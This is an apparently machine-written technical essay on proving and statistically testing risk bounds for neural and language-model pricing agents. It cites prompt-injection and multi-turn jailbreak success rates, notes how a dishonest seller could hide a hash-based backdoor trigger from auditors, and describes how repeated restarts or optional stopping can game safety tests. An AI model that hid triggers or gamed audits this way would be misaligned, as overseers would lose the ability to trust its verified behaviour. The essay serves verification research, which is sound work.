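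A risk of one in a billion per decision may still be too high for software that makes many decisions. A thousand copies of a pricing policy, each making 1,000 decisions a day, make a million decisions a day in total. At that risk per decision, the bound on the chance of at least one offer breaking the limit is 0.1% per day and 31% over a year.

The copies have to share one risk budget. If 100 copies each had a lifetime limit of 0.1%, the limit for the whole group would be about 9.5%. To keep the group within 0.1% when each copy makes 1,000 decisions, the risk per decision must be at most one in 100 million, which requires a margin of 19.1 at T = 1. The chain-rule argument still applies if the seller lists all the decisions in order of time, with simultaneous ones in any order, and every copy draws fresh random numbers. Copies that follow the cooling rule must also share one decision counter.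 If the copies can't communicate, the seller can give copy number k a budget of 6δ ÷ (π²k²) and let it cool on its own schedule.

If two copies use the same seed in the same situation, they make the same offer. This doesn't raise the average number of forbidden offers. A hundred such copies are less likely to make at least one forbidden offer than a hundred independent copies, but if one of them makes a forbidden offer, they all do.

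Shared weights create a similar problem for the proof itself. If the verifier has a bug or the input region leaves out a common situation, the error affects every copy. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, counts as a "single failure" any set of occurrences that cannot be shown to be independent, such as failures with a common cause. Its guidance document *System Design and Analysis* (2024) also treats common causes separately from the calculation of average probability per flight hour. A buyer who thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the seller's proof is wrong should add that to δ. This part of the risk stays the same however many copies there are and however finely δ is split.

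### Restarts and repeated requests

A buyer can get more decisions by asking again. In the worked example, about 12,300 requests give the buyer an even chance of seeing at least one forbidden offer. A program that sends one request per second can make that many in under three and a half hours. Whether the wait is worthwhile depends on how much the buyer would gain from the offer and lose by waiting.

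If the seller resets its budget for each new negotiation, the total risk can exceed δ. Under the cooling rule with δ = 0.001, the first decision in each negotiation is allowed a risk of about 0.0006. If a buyer opens 1,000 negotiations and leaves each one after the first offer, the limit on the probability of a forbidden offer rises to 46%. Resetting the counter for each customer has the same problem if buyers can open new accounts. The counter has to count every decision the seller's program makes under the promise, including those made by earlier versions of the network.

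The seller can also store its first answer to each situation and repeat it whenever the situation recurs. The buyer then gains nothing by repeating the same bid, but can still try different ones. At a given stock level, the five-price seller's region has 2,000 combinations of round and bid. If each had the risk from the worked example, there would be an 11% chance that at least one stored answer was a forbidden offer. That answer would be permanent, so any buyer who found it could use it repeatedly. Stored answers also make the seller predictable to returning customers.

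In published tests of repeated attempts, the risk grows, but more slowly than it would if attempts were independent and each succeeded at the average single-attempt rate. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes results for attacks that hide instructions in material a language model reads. Against Opus 5, the success rate was 0.2% for one attempt and 2.0% within 15, while independent attempts would give 3.0%. Against the older Opus 4.8, the rates were 0.5% and 5.5%, while independent attempts would give 7.2%. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a larger gap in another test. Success rose from 4.7% for one attempt to 63% within 100, while independent attempts would give 99%.

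A likely reason is that the targets differ. If some resist every attempt and others fail easily, the easy ones fail early and further attempts add little. The slowdown doesn't apply to a buyer who has found an easy situation, because each repeat carries that situation's full risk.

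## Using a model of the negotiation to get a tighter bound

A lifetime bound built from a single ε treats every decision as if it were the riskiest. Suppose a seller negotiates for at most ten rounds. In each of rounds 1 to 9, its probability of making a forbidden offer is at most one in a million, whatever the buyer bids. In round 10, the probability can reach 1%. A single ε for all ten rounds has to be 1%, so the chain rule gives a bound of 1 − 0.99^10, or about 9.6%. If the calculation keeps track of the round, it applies the 1% only once, and the bound falls to 1 − 0.999999^9 × 0.99, or about 1.0%.

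The lower figure depends on the fact that the negotiation reaches round 10 at most once. To use such facts, the seller needs a model of the negotiation that lists the possible situations and which situations can follow each one.

### What the model must allow the buyer to do

The model has to specify which variables make up a situation, which replies the buyer can give, and what situation results from each offer and reply. The seller can then calculate the risk backwards from the last decision. With no decisions left, the risk is zero. With k decisions left, the risk in situation s is:

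risk_k(s) = P(forbidden offer in s) + Σ π(s)(a) × max risk_{k−1}(s′)

The sum runs over the permitted actions a, and the maximum runs over every situation s′ that some reply to a could produce. If the negotiation ends, the remaining risk is zero. The maximum is inside the sum because the buyer replies after seeing the offer. The buyer can't see the sampler's draws in advance, so the formula averages over them.

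Replacing the maximum with an average over past buyers would make the bound wrong, because a buyer can seek out the riskiest situation. If only 1 in 20 past negotiations reached round 10, the average risk is about 0.05%, but the risk is 1% with a buyer who turns down nine offers.

Leaving out a possible move also makes the bound wrong. If the buyer could ask the seller to repeat the last round nine times, the risk would return to 9.6%. It is also easy to forget that the buyer might leave and come back with a fresh round count, or change the quantity. Including a move that no buyer would make may raise the bound but keeps it sound. Similarly, the maximum assumes that the buyer has full knowledge of the seller's stock, so the bound also covers buyers who can't see it.

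The seller's own rules can tighten the bound without any assumption about the buyer. If the program ends every negotiation after round 9, the bound drops to about 9 in a million.

### Working with groups of situations

The backward calculation needs the network's probabilities in every situation, and there may be too many situations to check one by one. Bacci and Parker's solution is an interval Markov decision process. In an ordinary Markov decision process, someone makes a choice at each step and chance then determines the next state. The interval version gives a range for each probability instead of a single number. The method has five steps:

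1. Divide the situations into groups.
2. For each group, prove a lowest and a highest probability for every action. Limits on the logits supply these ranges, as they supplied ε.
3. For each group and action, find a group that contains every situation that could come next. If two actions lead to the same group, add their ranges.
4. Imagine an opponent who picks the actual probabilities at each step. They must lie within the ranges and add up to 1, and the opponent makes them as harmful as possible.
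5. Calculate the highest probability of failure for each group with one decision left, then with two, and so on up to k.

Suppose another seller is riskier once it has come down to 80. A verifier has proved these ranges for its next offer, valid for every bid the buyer could make:

| Seller's last offer | Forbidden offer next | 80 next | 90 or 100 next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 or 100 | up to 0.01% | 10% to 30% | 69% to 90% |
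| 80 | up to 1% | 70% to 100% | up to 30% |

With one decision left, the risk is 0.01% after an offer of 90 or 100, and 1% after an offer of 80. When two decisions are left and the last offer was 90 or 100, the opponent first gives the forbidden offers their maximum probability, 0.01%, and then gives the next worst outcome, an offer of 80, its maximum, 30%. The remaining 69.99% goes to 90 or 100. The risk is therefore 0.0001 + 0.3 × 0.01 + 0.6999 × 0.0001, or about 0.32%.

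Repeating this for six decisions gives a bound of 3.0% for a seller that starts at 100. Using a single ε of 1% for every decision would give 5.9%. The model of the negotiation tightens the bound because the seller can't reach the risky group without first offering 80.

The 3.0% is a sound bound because the real probabilities always lie inside the ranges. The opponent could copy them exactly, so its worst choice is at least as harmful as the real seller. It may be much worse because, for example, the seller might have a 30% chance of dropping to 80 only in round 9, but the opponent can give itself that chance in every round.

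Splitting the groups reduces this slack, as it did for ε. In Bacci and Parker's model, the opponent then also chooses which piece the situation falls in. Their environments are deterministic, so an action always has the same result in the same state. Extending the model to a buyer would mean letting the opponent choose the buyer's reply as well.

Requiring the probabilities to add up to 1 also lowers the bound. In *Formal Verification of Stochastic Systems with ReLU Neural Network Controllers*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2021) studied robots whose movements include random noise. They prove only an upper limit on the chance of moving from one group to another, and multiply and add these limits step by step. In the pricing example, their method would raise the bound from 3.0% to 4.4%, because the upper limits in each row add up to more than 100%.

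Sun and colleagues recover some of the loss by merging groups that lie far apart. No single state is likely to lead to both of two distant groups, so the chance of reaching one or the other is at most slightly above the larger of their two limits, and adding the limits would overstate it.

### How tight the published bounds are

In 2022, Bacci and Parker tested their method on three control tasks, using networks with two hidden layers. They generally report the longest horizon they could check within three hours.

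| Task | Steps | Units per hidden layer | Lowest bound on failure | Highest bound on failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping a ball bouncing | 20 | 32 | 0.0 | 0.63 |
| Keeping behind another car | 7 | 64 | 0.031 | 0.62 |
| Balancing a pendulum | 6 | 64 | 0.057 | 0.057 |

The wide ranges come from the choice of groups. For the ball with a wide range of starting positions, rectangular groups gave a bound of 0.63 after 30 minutes, while eight-sided groups gave 0.0 after 33 minutes. The rectangles had grown so large that they overlapped with the unsafe region. Part of the problem was a shortcut that saves time by merging a new group into an older one that contains it. Without it, the rectangles gave a bound of 0.006, but the calculation took 91 minutes.

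A bound of 0.0 is surprising for a softmax policy, which gives every sequence of actions some probability. Either no sequence of 20 actions could stop the ball, or the bound is a very small number that was rounded to 0.0.

On the car task, computing the bound of 0.031 took 152 minutes, compared with 29 minutes for the bound of 0.62. For the pendulum, runs with finer settings and other shapes timed out. The true failure probability could be far below 0.057.

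A negotiation also has around 6 to 20 steps, but these bounds are weaker than the 0.48% over seven decisions that the five-price seller gets from the chain rule alone. A car crash results from a series of accelerations, none of which is forbidden on its own, so the proof has to follow the car's position, whereas one identifiable offer breaks a price floor. A full model is more necessary for promises about accumulated results, such as a month's profit.

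### Building the exact model

If there are few enough situations, the seller can avoid using groups. Gross and Spieker start from the first state, run the network and record the probability of every action. Their program does the same for each state those actions can lead to, until it finds no new ones. If the environment is also random, the program multiplies the probability of each action by the probability that it leads to a given state. In one example, the network chooses "up" 30% of the time, and "up" leads to a particular state 20% of the time, so that transition has a probability of 6%. Software called Storm then calculates the probability of failure from the resulting model.

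This method runs the network without analysing its internal calculations, so the number of states determines the size of the model, however many layers the network has. The largest example had 40,960 states and a network with two layers of 1,024 units, far larger than Bacci and Parker's networks. It took about 22 minutes, nearly all spent building the model.

That example was a climbing game in which the player must dodge falling objects. Gross and Spieker found that the probability of ever colliding was 0.0 if the policy always took its most probable action, but 1.0 if they included every action it could draw. The calculation had no time limit, so even rare mistakes had unlimited chances to occur. In two other games, both assumptions gave the same results to the number of digits shown.

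The method needs a finite list of states and actions and a policy with no memory. The seller with ten rounds, 200 bids and 500 stock levels meets these conditions. It has a million states, about 24 times as many as the climbing game. A seller that reads the last ten bids would need a separate state for each possible history, which is far too many.

Gross and Spieker's finished model also needs a probability for everything the environment does. For a negotiation, the seller would instead leave the buyer's replies open and search for the worst ones, which Storm can already do. Gross and Spieker used this kind of search with the agent's own actions left open, as if there were no trained policy, and the result was 1.0 in all four of their tests. To get a useful bound, the seller needs to leave only the buyer's replies open and keep the network's own probabilities.

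### Adding detail only where the proof needs it

*Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann, 2026) groups states using yes-or-no conditions called predicates, such as "x + y is at most 1". Two states belong to the same group if every condition has the same answer for both.

The randomness in this work comes from the environment. The neural policy always takes the same action in the same state, but chance affects the result. In one task, for example, a block may fall onto the table. The model also includes events without known probabilities, and an imaginary opponent picks the worst of them. A buyer's replies need the same treatment, although the experiments cover planning puzzles, not bargaining.

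The program first groups states by whether they are unsafe. A solver works out which groups can follow which under the policy, and the program computes the highest probability of reaching the unsafe group. If this probability is below the limit, the proof is complete, because the grouped model includes everything the real system can do.

If the probability is too high, the program collects paths to failure until their probabilities add up to more than the limit. It then checks whether the real system can follow them. A path may be impossible, or the network may take a different action. The paths may also begin in different starting states, in which case their probabilities shouldn't be added together. When the program finds such an error, it adds a condition that separates the states it had wrongly grouped, and tries again.

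Vinzent and colleagues ran the method on 32 combinations of task and network, with limits of 12 hours and 4 GB of memory. In 16 cases it narrowed the failure probability to a range no wider than 0.05. Ten of these networks failed at least 95% of the time. The lowest upper bound was 0.19, for a network with two layers of 64 units that stacked four blocks, and it took about two hours to compute. In ten of the unfinished cases, the method showed only that the probability lay between 0.1 and 1.

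Five general-purpose model checkers together finished only one case, so the specialized method is a clear advance. But we can't tell from the experiments whether it could prove that a risk is as low as 1 in 1,000, because none of the policies appears to have been that safe.

The method published by Vinzent and colleagues would also need changes before it could handle a softmax seller. In their models, the probabilities attached to an action are constants, but a softmax seller's probabilities change with every bid. As published, the method suits a seller that always takes its highest-scoring action.

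### Certificates

A supermartingale certificate can bound the risk without a step-by-step calculation, and the bound can hold for an unlimited number of steps. The certificate is a function V that assigns a number to every situation and meets three conditions:

- V is never negative.
- V is at least 1 wherever the seller has broken the promise.
- If the seller hasn't broken the promise, the average of V after the next step is no higher than V now.

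The probability that the seller ever breaks the promise is then at most the starting value of V. To prove this, we stop the process at the first violation, so that V no longer changes. The average of V over all runs can't rise at any step, so after t steps it is still at most its starting value. V is at least 1 in every run with a violation and at least 0 in every other run, so its average is at least the probability of a violation within t steps. That probability is therefore at most the starting value of V. This holds for every t, so the bound also holds for an unlimited number of steps.

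The exact failure probability meets all three conditions, and Abate and colleagues prove that it is the smallest function that does. So if a certificate gives a loose bound, a better certificate exists.

In a negotiation, the condition on the average must hold for every reply the buyer could give, with only the seller's random draws treated as chance. The proof then works against any buyer, including one who adapts.

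For the ten-round seller, V can be the sum of the risks of the remaining rounds. It is 0.01 before round 10, 0.010001 before round 9, and 0.010009 before round 1. If the next round has risk p and the later rounds have a total risk of R, the average value of V after the next round is p + (1 − p) × R. This is at most the current value, p + R. The value before round 1 gives the bound of about 1.0%.

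The running account of risk is also a certificate, with V equal to the remaining budget. If V is R and the next draw has risk p, the average value of V after the draw is p + (1 − p) × (R − p) = R − p × (R − p). This is never more than R, because the account only allows draws with p at most R.

If a buyer can keep returning the seller to a situation with a fixed risk p above zero, no certificate can give a useful bound. The condition on the average requires p + (1 − p) × V to be at most V, so V must be at least 1, and a bound of 1 proves nothing.

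### Training and checking a certificate

For complicated systems, people can train a neural network to serve as the certificate. Abate and colleagues penalize the network if V is below 1 at a violation, rises on average, or is high at the start. A solver called Z3 then looks for any state that breaks a condition, including states outside the training data. If it finds one, the program adds that state to the training data and trains the network again. Training can use sampled estimates of the average because soundness depends only on the final check.

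The paper tests this on 17 small programs that make random choices. The certificates have at most four units, and none of the programs contains a neural policy. For a robot moving along a road beside a cliff, the trained certificates bounded the probability of falling at about 0.06, compared with 0.45 for the best straight-line certificate. On the simplest programs, the trained certificates were slightly worse.

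A program that moves a robot along a line shows how loose a trained certificate can be. The robot starts at position 10, and at each step it moves down by 2 or up by 1 with equal probability. It stops below 0 and fails above 100. The trained certificates gave an average bound of 0.027 on the probability of failure, and the straight-line method gave 0.099.

A better certificate is V(x) = 1.618^(x − 101), where 1.618 is the golden ratio, (1 + √5) ÷ 2. A move down by 2 multiplies V by 0.382, and a move up by 1 multiplies it by 1.618. With the exact ratio, these factors average 1, so V never rises on average. V equals 1 at position 101, the first unsafe position, and about 10⁻¹⁹ at the start. The trained bound is sound but more than 10¹⁷ times too high. The trained networks have only three units, so their few straight pieces can't closely follow a function that grows by 62% at every position.

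To prove that a violation is very unlikely, a certificate V has to be much larger at unsafe states than at the start. Badings, Koops and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates*, make this easier by training the certificate network to output the natural logarithm of V. Their certificates start at 1 or below, so proving a failure probability of at most one in a million requires V to reach at least 1,000,000 at unsafe states, while its logarithm only has to rise from 0 to 13.8.

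This also speeds up the check. Badings and colleagues test a grid of points, then use a limit on how steeply the functions can change to cover the space between them. The smaller that limit is, the coarser the grid can be. In one worked example, the spacing could be more than 60 times wider in each dimension.

On four tasks with two state variables, they proved a success probability of 99.9999% in about three minutes or less on average. With three variables, they reached 99.9999% on one task and 99.99% on another. With four, they reached 99.99% within 90 minutes, but only for five of ten random starting points used in training. The policies and certificates were networks with three hidden layers of 128 units, much larger than Abate and colleagues' certificates.

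The training procedure can also adjust the policy to make a proof possible. A seller who adjusted the policy this way would have to check that the new network still bargained well.

The policies in these experiments are deterministic, and the randomness comes from noise in the environment. Averaging V would be easier for a softmax seller. Badings and colleagues have to divide a continuous range of noise into cells and assume the worst value in each, but the average for the five-price seller is a sum of five terms, one for each price. The verifier would still have to bound the five probabilities over each group of situations and test the sum against every reply the buyer could give.

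## What sampling can show when a proof is out of reach

The proofs described so far need access to the network's weights or outputs, and most published examples involve small networks. If the network is too large for a verifier, or the seller keeps it secret, an auditor can run the seller's program many times and count the forbidden offers. The count gives a statistical upper bound on how often the program makes such offers. The bound holds with a stated confidence, and only for the kinds of situations the auditor sampled.

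### From a clean test to an upper limit

Suppose each of N independent trials has the same unknown probability p of ending in a forbidden offer. The chance that all N trials are clean is (1 − p)^N. The Clopper-Pearson method, published in 1934, sets the upper limit at the value of p for which a clean test would have only a 5% chance:

- (1 − p)^N = 0.05
- p = 1 − 0.05^(1/N) ≈ 3/N

If n independent trials produce no violations, the true violation rate is at most about 3/n with 95% confidence, where 3 is a rounded value of ln 20. In Zhang and colleagues' study, seven models each had no critical violations in 1,800 negotiations. If those negotiations were independent, each model's true rate is at most 0.17% with 95% confidence, for that mix of negotiations.

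If k of the N trials end in a forbidden offer, the upper limit is the value of p at which k or fewer forbidden offers would occur with probability 5%. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026), which concerns filters meant to catch attacks, writes this limit as a quantile of the beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and N − k. *COIN* (2025) notes that standard statistical software computes it. When forbidden offers are rare, the limit is about 4.7/N after one, 6.3/N after two and 10.5/N after five.

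The 95% describes the test, not the seller: if the true risk were above the limit, a test this clean would happen less than 5% of the time. Higher confidence costs little, since 99% needs 4.6/N and 99.9% needs 6.9/N, but a lower ε costs a lot:

| Target ε | Clean trials needed (95% confidence) | Time at 1,000 trials a second | Margin needed for a proof at T = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 3 seconds | 7.6 |
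| 1 in a million | 3 million | 50 minutes | 14.5 |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 35 days | 21.4 |

A target a thousand times stricter requires a thousand times as many trials, whereas a proof requires only 6.9 more logit margin. The seller also has to be safer than the target ε to have a good chance of passing. If its true risk is a third of ε, it has a 37% chance of making no forbidden offers in the test. At a tenth of ε, the chance is 74%.

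The trials must be independent. *CORE-RL* (2026), which tests reinforcement-learning policies without looking inside them, draws a new starting state and new noise for each episode and resets the simulator in between. For a seller, one trial is a whole negotiation, because the offers within it share a buyer and a history. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) makes the same point about agents built on language models, where each step depends on the earlier context.

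Suppose an auditor samples 500 negotiations of six offers each and finds no forbidden offers. At 95% confidence, the upper limit on the share of negotiations with a forbidden offer is 0.6%. Treating the 3,000 offers as independent would give a limit of 0.1% per offer, but a seller that makes forbidden offers to 0.6% of its buyers in all six rounds could produce the same record.

### Sampling offers and sampling situations

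An auditor can sample many offers in one fixed situation, or sample many situations. In a fixed situation, sampling is wasteful if the auditor can read the logits, which give the exact probability in one run. In the worked example, the five-price seller's risk is 1 in 17,700. To show by sampling that this risk is below 1 in 10,000, the auditor would need about 30,000 clean draws, and the seller would have only an 18% chance of producing them.

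Sampling the offers makes more sense when the auditor can't see the logits, or when no short sum gives the probability of a forbidden offer. A language model, for instance, can express a forbidden price in a huge number of ways. Sampling also tests the whole running program, including errors that don't show up in the logits. For example, a random number generator might wrongly pick 60 once in 17 million draws, though it would take about 50 million draws to have a 95% chance of catching this.

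An auditor has to sample situations when there are too many to check. For the seller that reads the last ten bids, suppose the auditor draws 3 million of the more than 10²³ possible histories at random, reads the logits, and finds a negligible risk in every one. With 95% confidence, at most about one history in a million is dangerous. That still allows 10¹⁷ histories in which the seller always offers 70, of which a buyer needs to find only one.

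The limit also stops applying if the situations change. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) warns that using an alarm threshold outside the environment where it was set can make the rate of missed attacks arbitrarily high, and that the threshold itself gives no sign of the problem.

In *BEAVER*, Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025) combine a proof about outputs with sampling over inputs. They sample prompts that surround the same request with hostile instructions. For each prompt, they search the language model's possible outputs and prove limits on the probability of a bad response. They compute a 95% confidence interval for the share of prompts on which that probability is above a chosen threshold. The share was at least 42% for every task and model they tested.

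A lower limit like this is useful even against a buyer who chooses the prompts, because it proves that dangerous ones are common.

### When a test may stop

The 3/N rule assumes that the auditor fixed N in advance. A seller with a true risk of 1 in 1,000 has only a 5% chance of making 3,000 clean draws in a row. But if it starts again after every forbidden offer and reports only the successful run, it will eventually pass, after about 19,000 draws on average.

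Recalculating the 95% limit after every trial and stopping when it looks low enough is also invalid. The limit goes up and down at random, and with enough trials it will at some point fall below the true risk. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) likewise warns that a rule chosen after seeing the results needs its own calibration.

Testing many versions of a network makes it more likely that an unsafe one passes. If 20 unsafe versions each have a 5% chance of passing, there is a 64% chance that at least one does. An auditor can correct for this by limiting each unsafe version's chance of passing to 0.25%, which raises the number of clean trials needed from about 3/ε to 6/ε, where ε is the failure rate the test must rule out.

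An auditor who wants to stop at any time can keep a score instead. It starts at 1, and q is a guess at the seller's real risk, say ε/10. After each trial, the auditor multiplies the score by:

- (1 − q) ÷ (1 − ε) if the trial was clean
- q ÷ ε if it ended in a forbidden offer

If the true risk is exactly ε, the average multiplier is (1 − q) + q = 1, and if the risk is higher, the average is below 1. So the score never rises on average for a seller that misses the target. By the argument behind supermartingale certificates, the probability that such a seller's score ever reaches 20 is at most 1/20. The auditor can therefore stop as soon as the score reaches 20 and claim with 95% confidence that the risk is below ε.

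This is a one-sided form of Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test. For ε = 0.001, it takes about 3,330 clean trials instead of 3,000. A forbidden offer doesn't end the test, but it divides the score by ten, and the test then needs about 2,560 more clean trials to make up the loss.

*Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) uses another valid method, a confidence sequence, which gives limits that hold at every sample size at once. The limits come from Hoeffding's inequality, which requires more trials than necessary when failures are rare. Even with a sample size fixed in advance, showing that a risk is below 1 in 1,000 with this inequality takes about 1.5 million trials without a failure.

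### Estimating events too rare to sample

Importance sampling makes the rare event more common and then corrects for the change. Suppose an auditor draws the five-price seller's offers at T = 4 instead of T = 1. Forbidden offers then make up 5.9% of draws instead of 0.0056%. The auditor weights each forbidden offer by its probability at T = 1 divided by its probability at T = 4, so an offer of 70 counts as 0.00136 of an offer and an offer of 60 as 0.0003. On average, the weighted count per draw equals the true risk at T = 1.

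*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) does this for language models. The researchers make harmful answers more likely by adding a vector to the model's internal values, then sample from the altered model and reweight the results. They tested five open models on 313 harmful requests, sampling answers to each request separately because the randomness is in the answer. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling, and could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples.

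The paper checks its estimates against 10,000 ordinary samples per request and leaves out requests for which those samples contained no harmful answer. The rarest cases therefore went unchecked, including a published estimate of 5 × 10⁻¹². Even a reference estimate of 1 in 1,000 is imprecise, with a 95% interval from 0.00048 to 0.0018. The paper misprints the upper end as 0.00018, which is below the estimate.

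The estimates also changed greatly with the wording. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from Llama-3.1-8B was about 1 in 8 million, but it was 28% for the worst of 25 rewordings. A seller who gets a low estimate for one message therefore learns little about the same request in other words.

Importance sampling is reliable only if the altered model produces every important kind of failure often enough. The method is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions is correct, but the estimate from a single run can be far too low. If the altered model almost never writes the seller's one dangerous sentence, the estimate will probably be zero.

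Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, study random inputs instead, asking how often a randomly generated text makes a model choose a particular next token at temperature 0. Their models had one, two or four layers. The true probabilities, which they measured with 4.3 billion samples, ranged from 1 in a billion to 1 in 100,000. They allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs, too few for ordinary sampling to work.

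Importance sampling methods search for inputs that trigger a given token. Quadratic Logit Decomposition needs no such inputs. It records the model's internal values for many texts and splits each record into two parts. It then pairs every first part with every second part, which turns n records into n² artificial ones. This works only if the two parts are independent. Both approaches were more accurate than ordinary sampling, and importance sampling was the most accurate overall.

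These scores were computed after applying a correction fitted to the true probabilities, and an auditor wouldn't have those probabilities. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) removed the correction and reran the comparison on the same models and range. For the rarest tokens, importance sampling often found no trigger and returned zero, while Quadratic Logit Decomposition tended to overestimate.

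The paper's own method, a form of multilevel splitting, breaks one rare event into a series of more common ones. If a record has a 10% chance of getting past each of nine stages, it has a one in a billion chance of getting past all nine. The program keeps the records that come closest to producing the token, makes varied copies of them and repeats. Its estimates were closer to the truth on average than those of Quadratic Logit Decomposition, but more scattered. Some were far too low, because the program draws the copies from a fitted distribution that doesn't match the model's real internal values in extreme cases. Quadratic Logit Decomposition, the older method, did better when the scoring penalized underestimates heavily, as a buyer relying on a floor would want.

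Jones and colleagues extrapolate from small tests to large deployments. They estimate the probability of a harmful answer for each of 100 to 1,000 test queries, take the ten highest, and convert each probability p to the score −ln(−ln p). Extreme value theory predicts that these scores lie close to a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the number of queries, so they extend the line to deployments of 10,000 to 90,000 queries.

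The forecasts of the highest probability in the larger set were within a factor of 10 of the truth 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. The average error on a logarithmic scale was a factor of about 50, so some misses were very large. Forecasts of the chance of at least one harmful answer in up to 500,000 queries, made from 1,000 test queries, had an average error of a factor of about 20. The method gives no margin of error, and nothing guarantees that the line stays straight beyond the test queries. It also can't predict a fault that none of the test queries comes near.

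Wu and Hilton illustrate the problem with searching for failures using a model that outputs a cryptographic hash, a scrambled summary of its input. Finding an input that produces a given output is practically impossible, even though treating the hash as random makes the probability of that output easy to estimate. A dishonest seller could use a hash to hide a trigger, so that the program offers 70 only after a secret sequence of bids. The search would find nothing, and an extrapolation from ordinary bids would probably miss the trigger too.

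### Certificates for whole conversations

A statistical certificate for conversations depends on how the tester draws them. Wang and colleagues (2025) use a graph in which each node contains a question that might elicit dangerous information, and edges connect questions with similar meanings. The tester draws independent samples from this graph and applies the Clopper-Pearson method to the results. *Lumos* (2025), which presents a language for writing such tests, reproduces the graph as an example.

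Such a certificate limits the probability of a harmful result when conversations are drawn in the specified way. A seller could build a similar graph of bids and messages, and 300 sampled conversations without a harmful result would then support a limit of 1% per conversation. But the graph's author decides which moves can follow one another, so the limit doesn't cover a buyer who makes a move the graph leaves out.

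Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues study failures that require several steps in order. For example, an agent might sell below the floor only by finding an override code, opening the discount form, entering a false reason and confirming the sale. The tester starts the agent at the beginning of each step and checks whether it completes that step.

Suppose the agent fails all ten tests at each of the four steps. If the success probability is the same at every step, it is at most 8.8% with 97.5% confidence, and the chance of four successes in a row is at most 0.006%. If every failure sends the agent back to the start, these results support a 1% limit on the risk that it completes all four steps within 169 attempts. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, they support that limit for only 10 attempts.

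Forty tests can support such low figures only because the limits are multiplied together, which is valid only if each step's limit holds whatever happened before it. Suppose a hidden condition makes every step succeed in 1% of deployments, and every step fails in the rest. Tests of single steps would show a 1% success rate, and multiplying would give 0.01% for two steps, but the true risk of both succeeding would be 1%. The tests also can't show that the prepared starting points resemble the ones the agent would reach on its own.

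*Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (Liu, Chong and colleagues, 2026) aims for a worst-case guarantee instead. The adversary can adapt its messages during the conversation but can change only a few characters of a given text, five in the main experiments. Multiplying the limits for each turn, as the chain rule does, gives a weak bound. A guarantee of at least 95% safety per turn becomes a guarantee of only about 60% over ten turns.

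Sorting conversations into groups can give a better guarantee than using one worst case for every turn, because turns within a group and moves between groups can have separate safety limits. In one example, each turn within a group is 98% safe and each move between groups is 70% safe. A 20-turn conversation with at most three moves is then safe with probability at least 24%, compared with 12% if every turn has a worst case of 90%.

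The tests covered six models released in 2023 and 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, over 5 to 20 turns. The share of conversations that stayed safe was 19 to 30 percentage points above the certified bound. The comparison used a stronger attack than the certificate covers, one that gradually changes the subject of the conversation. But these results don't show that the bound is valid, because there may be a worse attack than the two tested.

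The certified figures depend on 100 samples for each group. Even if all 100 are safe, they support only 97% safety per turn with 95% confidence, which falls to 55% over 20 turns. The groups come from 500 harmless conversations, and their boundaries leave out about a tenth of each group's states. The theorem assumes that the groups cover every safe state, so the certificate may not apply if a buyer steers the conversation somewhere unusual.

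## When a language model writes the offer

The policies in the earlier proofs choose one action from a list. A language model instead writes its offer as text, one token at a time. At each step it computes a softmax distribution over its whole vocabulary, which Wadhwa and colleagues put at about 150,000 tokens for modern models. The sampler draws a token from this distribution and adds it to the text. The seller therefore has to bound the total probability of all the token strings that break the promise.

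### The probability of a string

The probability of a string is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each calculated from the prompt and the tokens already written. Suppose the model starts a reply with "I" with probability 0.5, continues with "can" with probability 0.8, then "do" with 0.6 and "90" with 0.4. The reply begins "I can do 90" with probability 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.4, or 9.6%.

The risks of individual tokens add up over a message. Suppose a message has 200 tokens and, at every point in it, the next token has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of completing a forbidden offer. By the chain rule, the message contains a forbidden offer with probability at most 2%. To limit that probability to 1 in 1,000, the limit per token would have to be 5 in a million. At a point where 1,000 tokens in the vocabulary could complete a forbidden offer, the margin test for that limit requires a gap of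 about 19 between the logits at T = 1.

It is also hard to say which tokens those are. The token "70" breaks the promise in "I can do 70" but not in "I have 70 in stock". The same price can appear as "seventy", "ten under 80" or "two for 140". Someone has to supply a checker, a program or person that decides whether a reply breaks the promise. A checker that looks for numbers below 80 would flag the sentence about stock and miss "seventy". Any bound on the model's risk covers only what the checker flags, so the seller also bears the risk of the checker's mistakes.

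A fixed output format removes most of this difficulty. Suppose the seller's program makes the model write each price in a separate field as exactly three digits, so that 90 becomes 090, and the contract counts only that field. The 80 forbidden strings, 000 to 079, then all start with 0 followed by a digit from 0 to 7. If each digit is a separate token, the model can break the promise only when it chooses the second one, and the margin needed for a limit of 1 in 1,000 falls from 19 to 9.0.

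A sampler that enforces this format with a mask can also mask the digits 0 to 7 after a leading 0, which makes a forbidden price impossible. The probability still matters if someone removes the mask, or if the model also writes free text that a buyer could treat as an offer.

### Searching the tree of possible replies

Wadhwa and colleagues bound the probability of a bad reply with a program called BEAVER. Like Gross and Spieker's method, it only has to run the network, so it can handle far larger models than an ordinary verifier can.

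All possible replies to a prompt form a tree. The root is the empty reply, and each branch adds one token. BEAVER explores the tree in this order:

1. Start with the empty reply, which has probability 1 and is unresolved.
2. Pick the unresolved string with the highest probability.
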